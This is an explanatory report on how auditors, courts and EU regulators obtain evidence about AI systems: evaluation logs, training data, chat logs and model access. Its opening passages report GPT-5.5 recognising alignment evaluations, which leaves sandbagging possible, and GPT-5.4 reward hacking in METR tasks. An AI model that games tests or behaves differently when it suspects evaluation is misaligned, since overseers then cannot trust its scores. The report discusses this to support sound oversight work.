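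Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows how access to raw reasoning can change a conclusion. Apollo put the model in a situation where it understood that high scores might lead the developer to block its release or make it unlearn something. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a related task. Someone who saw only the answers would probably conclude that the model does not deliberately underperform. But Apollo also reviewed the reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment evaluation in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. So the scores don't rule out that GPT-5.5 would underperform when it didn't suspect a test. This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in the result, although the 52% figure is unfavourable to it.

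An evaluator with only summaries could not have relied on that figure, because summaries tend to omit passing remarks that a task looks like a test. If the summaries had dropped such remarks in half of the relevant samples, the 52% would have become 26% with no change in the model. An evaluator with neither raw reasoning nor summaries could still compare scores with and without the threat of consequences, but would have little evidence of whether the model suspected a test.

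Raw reasoning has limits too, because what a model writes may not reflect what determined its answer. The reasoning is also harder to share. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so the public will usually see a percentage and perhaps a few passages, even when the evaluator has read everything. These limits hardly matter for the 0.4% claim, which concerns answers. They matter much more if a developer claims that its model behaves the same way whether or not it detects a test.

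### What OpenAI asks evaluators to disclose

OpenAI's playbook also sets out what an outside evaluator's report should contain. These are recommendations with no legal force, and OpenAI makes them subject to security and confidentiality concerns. For tests in which a model acts over many steps, the report should describe:

- the claim, meaning whether the test compares systems, estimates the limit of a capability or tests safeguards;
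- the content of the test, in enough detail for readers to understand which skills or failures it covers;
- the tested system, including the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, its safeguards and the harness (the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and retries);
- the budget of turns, tokens, attempts, time and money;
- the elicitation methods, meaning how the evaluator tried to draw out the model's best performance or worst behaviour;
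- the validity checks for problems such as refusals, sandbagging or prior exposure to the test questions.

OpenAI cites a cyber test by UK AISI in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A reader who sees only the score might mistake it for the best the model can do. An auditor with a native Inspect log can check, because the log records which limit, if any, stopped each sample. If most attempts ended when the tokens ran out, the score is only a lower bound.

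In METR's test of GPT-5.4, the model's raw success rate implied that it could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Once METR excluded those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI wants reports to state which successes the evaluator disqualified and why. To check those decisions, an auditor needs the full transcripts with their tool calls. A searchable PDF might be enough if it includes the complete transcripts and not only the final answers.

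Changes to test software also belong in a report. When METR moved its tests from the Vivaria framework to Inspect, it reported the change and retested models under the new setup so readers could still compare them.

The playbook would have helped only partly in the invented case. It mentions attempts, retries and refusals, but its list doesn't specifically include the number of samples lost to errors, and the 30 harmful answers were among those samples. A report could therefore follow the list and still give a misleading 0.4%. The playbook also doesn't call for evaluators to hand over their logs, so readers of the report can't recount the results.

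OpenAI also has a stake in these rules because evaluators test its models. It asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, on the grounds that users are likely to rely on the same interface. This is sensible, but it makes the result depend partly on OpenAI's software, so evaluators should give the Codex version in their reports. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the playbook as part of a wider effort that includes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and which will turn standards into criteria for assessors. If Appia adopts the playbook's list, it should add the counts of errored and unscored samples, which Inspect already provides.

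### Users' data, system prompts and the size of the log

Developers have reasonable objections to handing over native logs. Logs of real use contain people's conversations, such as the 20 million ChatGPT conversations that a US court ordered OpenAI to produce. Test logs usually contain less personal data, because testers wrote the prompts, but they can reveal a system prompt that the company considers a trade secret.

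Native data make selective redaction easier in one respect. Each value has its own field, so a program can replace one field in all 10,400 samples and leave the scores, times and errors intact. Someone blacking out page images has to find the same information on every page.

Replacing names and account numbers with pseudonyms is usually better than blanking them out. If the same person always gets the same code, an auditor can see whether 30 harmful conversations came from 30 users or from one persistent user. An ordinary hash of an email address is a poor code because anyone could hash a list of known addresses and look for matches. The developer can prevent this by including a secret key in the calculation and not sharing it.

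A developer can also replace the system prompt with its hash. The auditor can then confirm that every sample used the same prompt. If the developer also supplies the hash of the prompt in its public product, the auditor can check whether the two hashes match. But the auditor couldn't tell from the hash whether the prompt included extra safety instructions written for the test. If the two hashes differ, someone independent needs to read both prompts, perhaps on the developer's premises.

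Field-level redaction works least well on free text, because a user may type a name, an address or a medical history in the middle of a question, where a program can easily miss it. A program that removes too much may delete the words that made an answer harmful. For logs of real use, the developer should therefore combine redaction with limits on who can see the data. It should also list which fields it changed and why, much as the SEC requires each production to include a list of redacted documents and the reasons for the redactions.

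An auditor can learn some of the most useful facts without seeing any conversations. Inspect's log header contains the settings and overall results but no samples. In the invented case, the header would show that only 10,000 of the 10,400 samples were completed. A developer reluctant to hand over a full log could start with the header, and the auditor could then ask for the 400 errors.

The size of logs is a stronger reason to avoid static pages than to avoid native logs. UK AISI notes that logs can reach several gigabytes. At 3,000 characters a page, one gigabyte of plain text would fill about 330,000 pages. With native logs, software can read the header, then a short summary of each sample, then only the full conversations the auditor selects.

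Instead of reading the whole log, the auditor in the invented case could read the 40 answers that the developer marked harmful, all 400 errors and a random 1,000 of the rest. At a minute each, that takes 24 hours, or about three working days. She could search the remainder with a transcript-analysis tool such as Docent, from the evaluator Transluce. Transluce's *Inspect* explains that Docent can import .eval files directly. An automated search can miss things, so she should run it on the answers she has already read and see how many of the harmful ones it finds.

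## How have courts let experts examine AI systems without making them public?

Redaction works better for a log than for source code. To understand how a program works, an expert has to search the code and follow it from file to file, so a copy with pieces missing is of little use, but a complete copy is worth stealing. US courts usually keep the code in one place and have the expert inspect it there. Judges have since adapted this arrangement to AI training data and users' conversations. They have also had to decide how to handle secret software whose results can lead to people losing their jobs or their liberty.

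### The source code protocol

The federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a template for cases that involve trade secrets. The Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents* has an optional section on source code. Parties who adopt it proceed roughly as follows:

1. The company that owns the code labels it "Highly Confidential – Source Code". It may do so only if disclosure would create a substantial risk of serious harm that milder measures could not avoid.
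2. The other side names its expert and sends a CV, a list of everyone who has paid the expert for work in the field in the past five years, and a list of the cases in which the expert has testified. Past and current employees of a party or its competitors don't qualify. The company has 14 days to object, and if the dispute reaches a judge, it has to prove that the risk outweighs the need.
3. The company puts the code on a secured computer with no internet or network connection, in a secured room, often at its lawyers' office. The expert must be able to review and search the code reasonably well, but may not copy any of it onto a device. The company may watch her, but only to make sure that she doesn't record or copy anything.
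4. The expert can ask for paper copies of limited passages that she needs for a report, a court filing, a deposition or the trial. She can't ask for printouts as a way of reading the code in the first place. The company numbers the pages, and her side keeps them locked up and never scans them.
5. For two years after the case ends, nobody who saw the code may help to draft or amend patent claims on the same subject.

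The protocol pairs searchable files for testing with static pages for exhibits, much as litigants do with spreadsheets. The template doesn't use the word "native" or guarantee that the code will run, so an expert who wants to run the program has to negotiate for that separately. Reading the code can reveal that a program discards certain records, but the expert may have to run it to find out how many. Reading the code reveals even less about a language model, because the model's answers depend on weights that the source code doesn't contain.

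Some companies ask for stricter terms. In *EPL Holdings v. Apple* (2013), the court made the plaintiff's reviewers take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied and banned mobile phones from the room, though Apple promised a landline, according to eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*. The court also refused to let the plaintiff make electronic copies. Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents* reports that such orders have become more restrictive, and cites a 2012 law review article on "overly-protective" orders that limit examiners to handwritten notes. Handwritten notes might be enough to check whether a program uses a patented method, but they would hardly be enough to recount 10,000 scores.

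The two-year ban is narrower than the proposal to stop embedded assessors from working at two laboratories at once. The court's template bars the activity in which the expert could most easily misuse what she learned, but leaves her free to take most other work. A footnote suggests that the parties may also restrict an expert's other work until the case ends. Few people are qualified to evaluate AI systems, so a narrow ban like this would probably keep more of them available than exclusive engagements would.

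### Searching OpenAI's training data

Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to know which of their works it had used to train its models. In 2024, lawyers for authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates agreed to inspect the training data in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a locked-down computer without internet access, Futurism reported. OpenAI had never let outsiders see the data before.

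The arrangement closely resembles the source code protocol, but experts can't usefully inspect a training dataset by reading it. They have to compare it with millions of articles, which takes software, computing power and long uninterrupted runs. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI's lawyer told Magistrate Judge Ona Wang that the company also lacked tools to search the datasets efficiently. The judge ordered a "sandbox", a tightly controlled environment where the newspapers' experts would run the searches themselves.

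The newspapers soon complained about it. In a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes *The New York Times* and the *Daily News*, described nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They alleged that OpenAI had refused to install some of the software they supplied and had shut down searches in progress.

On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) set aside for searching its training data. Austin (2024) reports in eDiscovery Today that the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of that month. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names. The plaintiffs said they therefore couldn't use the recovered data to determine where OpenAI had used their articles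 to build its models. A match proves that an article is somewhere in the data, but an expert needs to know which file contained it to connect it to a particular dataset and to the models trained on that dataset.

According to MediaPost's *AI data wipe*, the plaintiffs said they had "no reason to believe" that the erasure was intentional. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the *Times* requested a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the plaintiffs were wrongly using to store results. OpenAI says that no actual data were lost and that the *Times* only had to rerun its searches.

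Whichever account is right, the experts kept their results on a machine the other side administered. A protocol for AI data should let experts back up their results, including file paths, to storage the developer can't change. A list of file paths and match counts exposes little of the dataset, so the developer has no strong reason to refuse.

After the loss, the plaintiffs spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. Each search produces a computed answer, which the plaintiffs could check only by repeating the search in the sandbox. They now allege that OpenAI had been able to search its training data for their articles all along, citing April 2026 testimony from OpenAI's designated witness, Vincent Monaco. The public version of their motion redacts much of that testimony. In August, OpenAI told the court that the plaintiffs had mischaracterised events and were objecting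 to routine discovery practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

The dispute shows why a judge should treat a developer's statement that it can't run a search as carefully as any other company attestation. Judge Wang designed the sandbox partly around such a statement. She could have asked for a sworn description of the company's existing search tools before the inspection began.

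### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

In January 2024, OpenAI called regurgitation, in which a model reproduces text from its training data, "a rare bug". To test that claim, an outsider needs to know how often ChatGPT regurgitated text in conversations with real users, and only OpenAI has those conversations.

The plaintiffs asked for a random sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and proposed 20 million, which the plaintiffs accepted as a first step. OpenAI spent about two and a half months removing personal details from the sample. It then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

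OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer users, but the plaintiffs could not have checked what the search missed. Suppose 1,000 of the 20 million conversations reproduced a news article and OpenAI's search found 600. The plaintiffs would have received those 600 and had no way to find the other 400. With the full sample, they could write a better search.

OpenAI had a serious privacy argument against producing its sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs. The sample contained whole conversations, while the large sample already produced in the music publishers' case against Anthropic contained only single prompts with their answers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reported that OpenAI compared producing whole conversations to eavesdropping on an entire conversation rather than a five-second fragment. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) added that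 Anthropic had offered its sample voluntarily, so the judge in that case had never ruled on whether a company must hand over a sample without filtering it for relevance.

Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs. She found that the company had not explained why the protective order and its own removal of personal details were inadequate to protect users' privacy. When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, she said it should not have spent time and money de-identifying the whole sample if it never intended to produce it.

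District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order requiring OpenAI to turn over 20 million chat logs in January 2026. He found that the smaller sample, the de-identification and the protective order gave users enough protection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had compared its users to people whose phones the government had tapped, but Judge Stein thought its users had a weaker privacy interest because they had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. He also held that a judge doesn't have to order the least burdensome form of discovery, as the National Law Review explained.

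OpenAI produced the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly 950 per conversation. The company had used an AI tool to find personal details, then added further layers of redaction. At a hearing in January, Judge Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI sent a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before fact discovery closed. The News Plaintiffs complain that it still hides some of their own names and web domains, which experts can't search for once they have been deleted.

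The sample had another defect. OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The plaintiffs put the total at about 10%, although the two figures appear to come to nearer 9%. A sample stays random after such replacements only if the reason for them has nothing to do with what the expert is measuring. The plaintiffs say that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched news articles from the web in real time. If so, the sample has the same problem as the invented test, where the 400 failed prompts weren't typical of the rest.

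OpenAI also told the plaintiffs that it had no documentation "detailing the meaning of all the fields in conversation logs", so the experts could read and re-count the conversations but had to work out what some of the fields meant. Rerunning the conversations would have resolved little, because the models and the web pages had since changed.

In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before its filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The plaintiffs say these include 78 million conversations that OpenAI had already stripped of personal details by June 2023 for its own study of regurgitation. OpenAI had argued that those logs were unrepresentative. In May it said the main dataset had been available on the plaintiffs' inspection machine since April 2025. If so, an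 expert could have opened it from then on but had no way of knowing what it was. An inspection should therefore start with an index that describes each dataset.

The plaintiffs now want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations at all. OpenAI calls this an "end run around proving their case", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

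While OpenAI was under an order to preserve its chats, the two sides in the same litigation also agreed to a much less intrusive form of production. The plaintiffs would receive counts of how often various keywords appeared, with no link to a particular chat or user, MLex reported. Such counts can help the parties choose what to sample, but they can't show whether a conversation that mentions the *Times* copies one of its articles or only refers to the newspaper.

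Access to the conversations was limited throughout. OpenAI said that only the *Times*' outside lawyers and their hired technical consultants would see them, and that its controls would stop them from copying or printing data that wasn't directly relevant.

### Five million prompts in *Concord v. Anthropic*

Music publishers led by Concord allege that Anthropic's Claude reproduces their song lyrics. They wanted to search six months of prompts and answers, from September 2023 to March 2024, for lyrics of any kind. The Northern District of California's *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025) required a statistically significant sample instead, because Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen thought that searching the whole set would be too burdensome.

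The judge attached conditions that any auditor might copy. Anthropic had to keep each answer with its prompt and include records from before and after the lawsuit began. It also could not argue later that the sample was unrepresentative, which gave it a reason to make the sample representative.

The two sides then argued about size. They agreed on a confidence level of 95% and expected about 6 relevant records in every 100,000, a rate of 0.00006. They disagreed about the margin of error, which here means the uncertainty as a share of that rate. A standard formula by the statistician William Cochran gives the sample size *n*:

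*n* = *z*² × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *r*²)

Here *z* is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, *p* is the expected rate and *r* is the relative margin of error. The formula gives these results for the three margins:

| Who chose the margin | Margin of error | Prompt-answer pairs needed | Relevant pairs to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | About 1.0 million | About 61 |
| Judge van Keulen | 11.3% | About 5.0 million | About 300 |
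| Publishers | 5% | About 25.6 million | About 1,540 |

In the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), the judge chose a sample of 5 million pairs. If 300 of them turn out to be relevant, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 5.3 to 6.7 in 100,000. The sample has to be large because the behaviour is rare. At that rate, an expert would expect to find fewer than one relevant pair in 10,000, the size of the invented test with its 40 harmful answers.

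Anthropic had to pick 2.5 million pairs at random from 22 September to 18 October 2023, and another 2.5 million from the following five months. This let the publishers compare Claude's behaviour before and after they sued. Because the first period lasted 27 days and the second 156, an expert who wants a rate for the whole six months has to weight each half by the number of records in its period. The estimate for each half is also less precise, with a margin of error of about 16%.

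A citation error counted against Anthropic's proposal. Its expert's declaration cited an article with an invented title and the wrong authors because the company's lawyers had used Claude to format the citation. The judge struck the paragraph containing the citation and said the error affected the declaration's overall credibility.

Anthropic could replace customers' names and email addresses with pseudonyms if it kept a key and linked each pseudonym to its user's prompts. It had to identify its own staff and any prompts it knew came from the publishers, since the publishers' tests might otherwise have been mistaken for ordinary use. The judge let Anthropic mark all prompts and answers "Confidential" and use the stricter "Attorneys' Eyes Only" level for its training datasets and most detailed usage figures.

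The publishers could test the rate claim without the model's weights, since they could read every pair in these records, run their own searches and recount. They could also give Claude new prompts, as any customer could.

The publishers had produced 4,659 of their own prompts, with the answers, to support their case, and Anthropic asked for the prompts that had failed. A court would judge those examples differently if the investigators had needed 500,000 attempts rather than 5,000. Judge van Keulen refused the request at first, because prompts written by lawyers reveal how the lawyers think. Later, she ordered the publishers to state how many of their prompts appeared in a set of 15,000, how many of those produced lyrics, and how many triggered Claude's safeguards or failed in some other way, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025).

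In December 2025 the magistrate judge went further and ordered the publishers to hand over every prompt their investigators had used after the lawsuit began, including failed prompts and those drafted by lawyers, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision magistrate judge allows deposition of Anthropic CEO Amodei* (2025). For prompts from before the lawsuit, she thought the ratio of successes to failures was enough, according to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production* (2026). Outside evaluators can make the same compromise by keeping their prompts secret but reporting how many they tried.

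The number of logs at issue has kept growing. In July 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million prompts and answers for the lyrics litigation, half from before 28 January and half from the eight weeks after it (Mealey's, *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says*, 2026). Choosing the sample before the company deletes anything avoids the substitutions that spoiled the one from OpenAI.

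### Software that makes decisions about people

In the copyright cases, an AI system's output is evidence that a company copied something. Other lawsuits involve a plaintiff or defendant who was harmed by the output and wants to know whether it was right.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court considered a defence request to see the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA points to one person. Prosecutors wanted to use the program to tie Corey Pickett to items police recovered after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. The software's maker, Cybergenetics, offered an inspection on terms his lawyers considered unworkable, including heavy liability for leaks. Its founder, Mark Perlin, said the program had about 170,000 lines, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

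The prosecution argued that published validation studies had already shown that the program worked. Those studies test the program's accuracy on samples whose contributors are known, and they are good evidence, but they may not include the unusual combination of inputs that triggers a bug. The court noted that reviewers of another DNA program, used by New York City's crime laboratory, had found a function in the code that discarded data without telling users.

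The court gave the defence access to the code, testing records, bug reports and change logs under a protective order that kept the code secret from the public. This was a sensible answer to Perlin's calculation, because an expert with a list of known bugs doesn't have to read 170,000 lines in order. The defence could now test the software's reliability, which the trial judge still had to rule on.

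In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged the district's use of EVAAS, a statistical system owned by the software company SAS that scored them by their pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers with low scores, but it didn't check the scores, and SAS kept its methods secret even from the district. During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert saw much more of the code than any teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. Each teacher's score also depended on everyone else's, so an error in one could alter the rest.

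The district conceded that teachers could not replicate their scores. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers go to trial on their claim that this violated due process. He reasoned that if a public body can't dismiss people fairly on the basis of a secret calculation, a court should strike down the policy rather than force SAS to reveal its trade secrets. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

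The two decisions suggest different remedies for an untestable claim. A court can order more access, as in *Pickett*, or stop the organisation from relying on the result. The second remedy suits cases where the software's user doesn't control the code, and it gives vendors a commercial reason to make their systems testable.

Two later cases concern private companies. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that the company's hiring software screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 and over, and ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched on its HiredScore features. These rulings settled who might be part of the case. To test the age claim, an expert would need records, in their original format, that link each applicant's age to the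 software's recommendation and the employer's decision. She could run her own calculations on these records without seeing any source code. Some of them belong to Workday's customers, so she may have to collect them from many employers. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, families of Medicare patients allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to cut off their relatives' nursing care. Because patients who appeal a refusal usually win, the families claim that the program is wrong more than 90% of the time. But by their own account, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those patients probably had stronger cases than the rest. To find the real error rate, a doctor would have to review a random sample of all the refusals.

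The contract claims that a federal judge allowed to proceed in February 2025 raise the narrower question of whether clinicians made the decisions, as the patients' policies promised. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides its staff. An expert could test this without making nH Predict's code public, by comparing the predicted and actual discharge dates in each patient's records and checking how often clinicians departed from the prediction. Later in 2025, the court refused to initially limit discovery to the named patients' own claims, which matters because a handful of files could not reveal a pattern across cases.

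Experts usually explain software results to a court, and a judge can exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the same reliability test to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. Public comment on the draft closed in February 2026, and under the usual rulemaking timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

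## What must developers give auditors and regulators under AI and platform laws?

Discovery is open only to parties to a lawsuit. Regulators can ask for evidence without suing, and some laws extend that right to researchers or require companies to hire an auditor. The EU has the most detailed rules on the form of access. American AI laws mostly require companies to publish documents or commission an audit, and don't specify what the auditor gets to see.

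### What already applies in the EU

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), regulators can enforce an EU rule only once it is "applicable", and entry into force often only begins a transition period.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These are AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and border control, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duties for sensitive areas will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those for regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

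The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

| Provision | Who can ask | What they can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 74 | National market surveillance authorities | Documentation and datasets for high-risk systems; source code as a last resort | Applies, but the high-risk duties it helps to enforce do not |
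| Article 91 | The Commission | Documents and information about a general-purpose model | Applies |
| Article 92 | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Access to the general-purpose model itself | Applies |
| Code of Practice | Outside evaluators whom the developer engages | "Appropriate" access to the model, information and time | Voluntary |

### High-risk systems: data before source code

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check whether products on sale are safe and legal. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 74* entitles them to "full access" to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing datasets, as far as their work requires. Where appropriate, and with security safeguards, the developer has to provide this access through an API or another remote tool. An authority can therefore query a large dataset without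 either side having to move a copy.

Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons, and it can get the code only if it needs it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and has either exhausted the tests and audits based on the developer's data and documentation or found them insufficient. This order suits systems that learn from data, because their behaviour depends more on the data and weights than on the code. It would have suited the DNA software in *Pickett* less well, because the worry there was a bug that the published validation studies might have missed. An authority would have had to argue that the studies were insufficient before it could look for the bug.

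Article 74 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention model weights. The Commission's newer rules on general-purpose models list weights and source code separately, which suggests that a right to source code doesn't include the weights. An authority that wants to run a high-risk system may have to obtain it as a customer would. The EU's general product-safety rules let authorities acquire product samples, even under a cover identity, and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 lets them do this remotely.

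Article 21 lets authorities request the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, if the developer controls them. Developers must keep these logs for at least six months, so if an authority opens an investigation a year after an event, the developer may have lawfully deleted them.

Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*. But the requirements that would justify a request for source code don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so in December 2026 an authority could hardly show that it needed the code to check them.

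### Information requests about general-purpose models

The 0.4% claim in the invented case concerns a chat model, so the Commission would probably be the one to investigate it. Its AI Office also has exclusive powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. An app like ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, is one such system.

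*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

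Unlike Rule 34, Article 91 has no default form of production and no procedure for arguing about one. The Commission therefore needs to name the form in its request, as a litigant does. If the Commission asked for the native log with all errored samples, the developer would risk a fine by leaving out the 400 prompts that never got a score.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs evaluations and penalty proceedings, adds a minimum standard. Companies must send documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which ties each file to an identified signer and reveals later changes. If a file is "inoperable or unusable" and the sender doesn't correct it when given the chance, the European Commission treats it as not received. This rule would exclude a corrupted database but probably not a PDF of 10,000 answers, which anyone can open even though the format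 prevents an automatic recount.

### Access to the model itself

Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may also evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do this to check a developer's compliance when information requests have not produced enough. It can also investigate EU-level risks from the most capable models, without having to request information first. For either purpose, the Commission can request access to the model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

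The July 2026 implementing regulation turns this general wording into an unusually specific list. In its decision requesting access, the Commission must name the technical means, tools, components, conditions and time limit. The access may include:

- APIs and the developer's internal access;
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction.

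The access may extend to everything the developer's own employees can do. The developer must also ensure that technical constraints don't materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission may set minimum levels for performance, response time and throughput. Throughput matters because, at one prompt a minute, rerunning the 10,000 prompts in the invented case would take a week, and running them ten times to measure the random variation would take ten weeks.

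The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This helps keep the test prompts secret. But those logs could help detect an evaluator who misuses the access, so the Commission would need to keep good records of its own.

The list describes what the Commission may ask for, and the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. A cautious request could still yield only ordinary API access. The regulation also doesn't require developers to keep old model snapshots. The Commission has five years to fine a developer for a breach, and requesting documents or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. If the developer has retired the tested model by then, the Commission can read the log but can't rerun the test.

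The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, from its scientific panel or through public procurement. It has to consider their ties to AI developers, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The evaluators who know these models best often work for the developers under contract, so the Commission will have to decide how much of this work it can accept. Developers can object to an expert only if they give reasons, and the Commission decides whether to accept the objection.

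### How the AI Act protects secrets

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. Recital 167 mentions intellectual property, trade secrets, confidential business information and national security in particular. Under Article 78(2), authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The implementing regulation extends these duties to outside experts.

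The duty to delete could make an evaluation hard to check years later. An authority could reduce the problem by keeping a hash of each file, so that a reviewer could later check the developer's copy against it.

In penalty proceedings, the accused developer has a right to see the evidence, some of which may contain another company's secrets. The regulation handles this much as a US protective order would. The developer gets versions with the secrets redacted, while a small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually see the full documents, electronically or at the Commission's premises. These outsiders can't be the developer's employees and may use the material only for the case. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, that person must tell the Commission and confirm that they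 no longer have access.

The Commission may require a company that claims secrecy to justify the claim for each document or part of a document, supply a version with the secrets redacted, and briefly describe each redaction. If the company doesn't do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. OpenAI would have found it hard to describe each of 19 billion redactions, even briefly. A rule like this encourages companies to redact by field, because one description can then cover the same field in every record.

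### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Commission will not test every model, so the Act relies heavily on developers' own assessments. Independent experts drafted a code to help developers meet the Act's requirements, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way.

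The chapter on safety and security covers outside testing, and the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the relevant appendices. Signatories must ensure that independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, which in the Act means large-scale harm from the most capable models. They are exempt if they have already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality protocols.

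The developer must give evaluators adequate access. The Code's examples include the model's activations, its gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output), its logits (the raw scores it converts into token probabilities), its chains of thought, and the versions with the fewest safety measures. This is far more than the black-box access most outside evaluators get. But these are only examples, and the signatory makes the initial decision about what is adequate for its model.

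In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that "appropriate" access under the Code can mean best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative processes", and they propose three Access Levels, one for each. They note that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after the Code came out. The Commission couldn't enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until almost a year later, so this example shows what developers did voluntarily but doesn't settle what the Commission will accept.

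Companies' public commitments can be vaguer than the Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its safety framework under the Code, says that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, and that these "may include independent third-party evaluators". It doesn't describe what access those evaluators would get, so an outsider can't use it to check whether OpenAI gave them enough. The Code's exceptions may explain the cautious wording.

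### Who decides whether something is a trade secret?

Regulators and experts can see secrets under a duty of confidentiality, but ordinary people usually can't. The EU Court of Justice considered what they are entitled to see in Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She used her right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet gave her information that suggested she was creditworthy.

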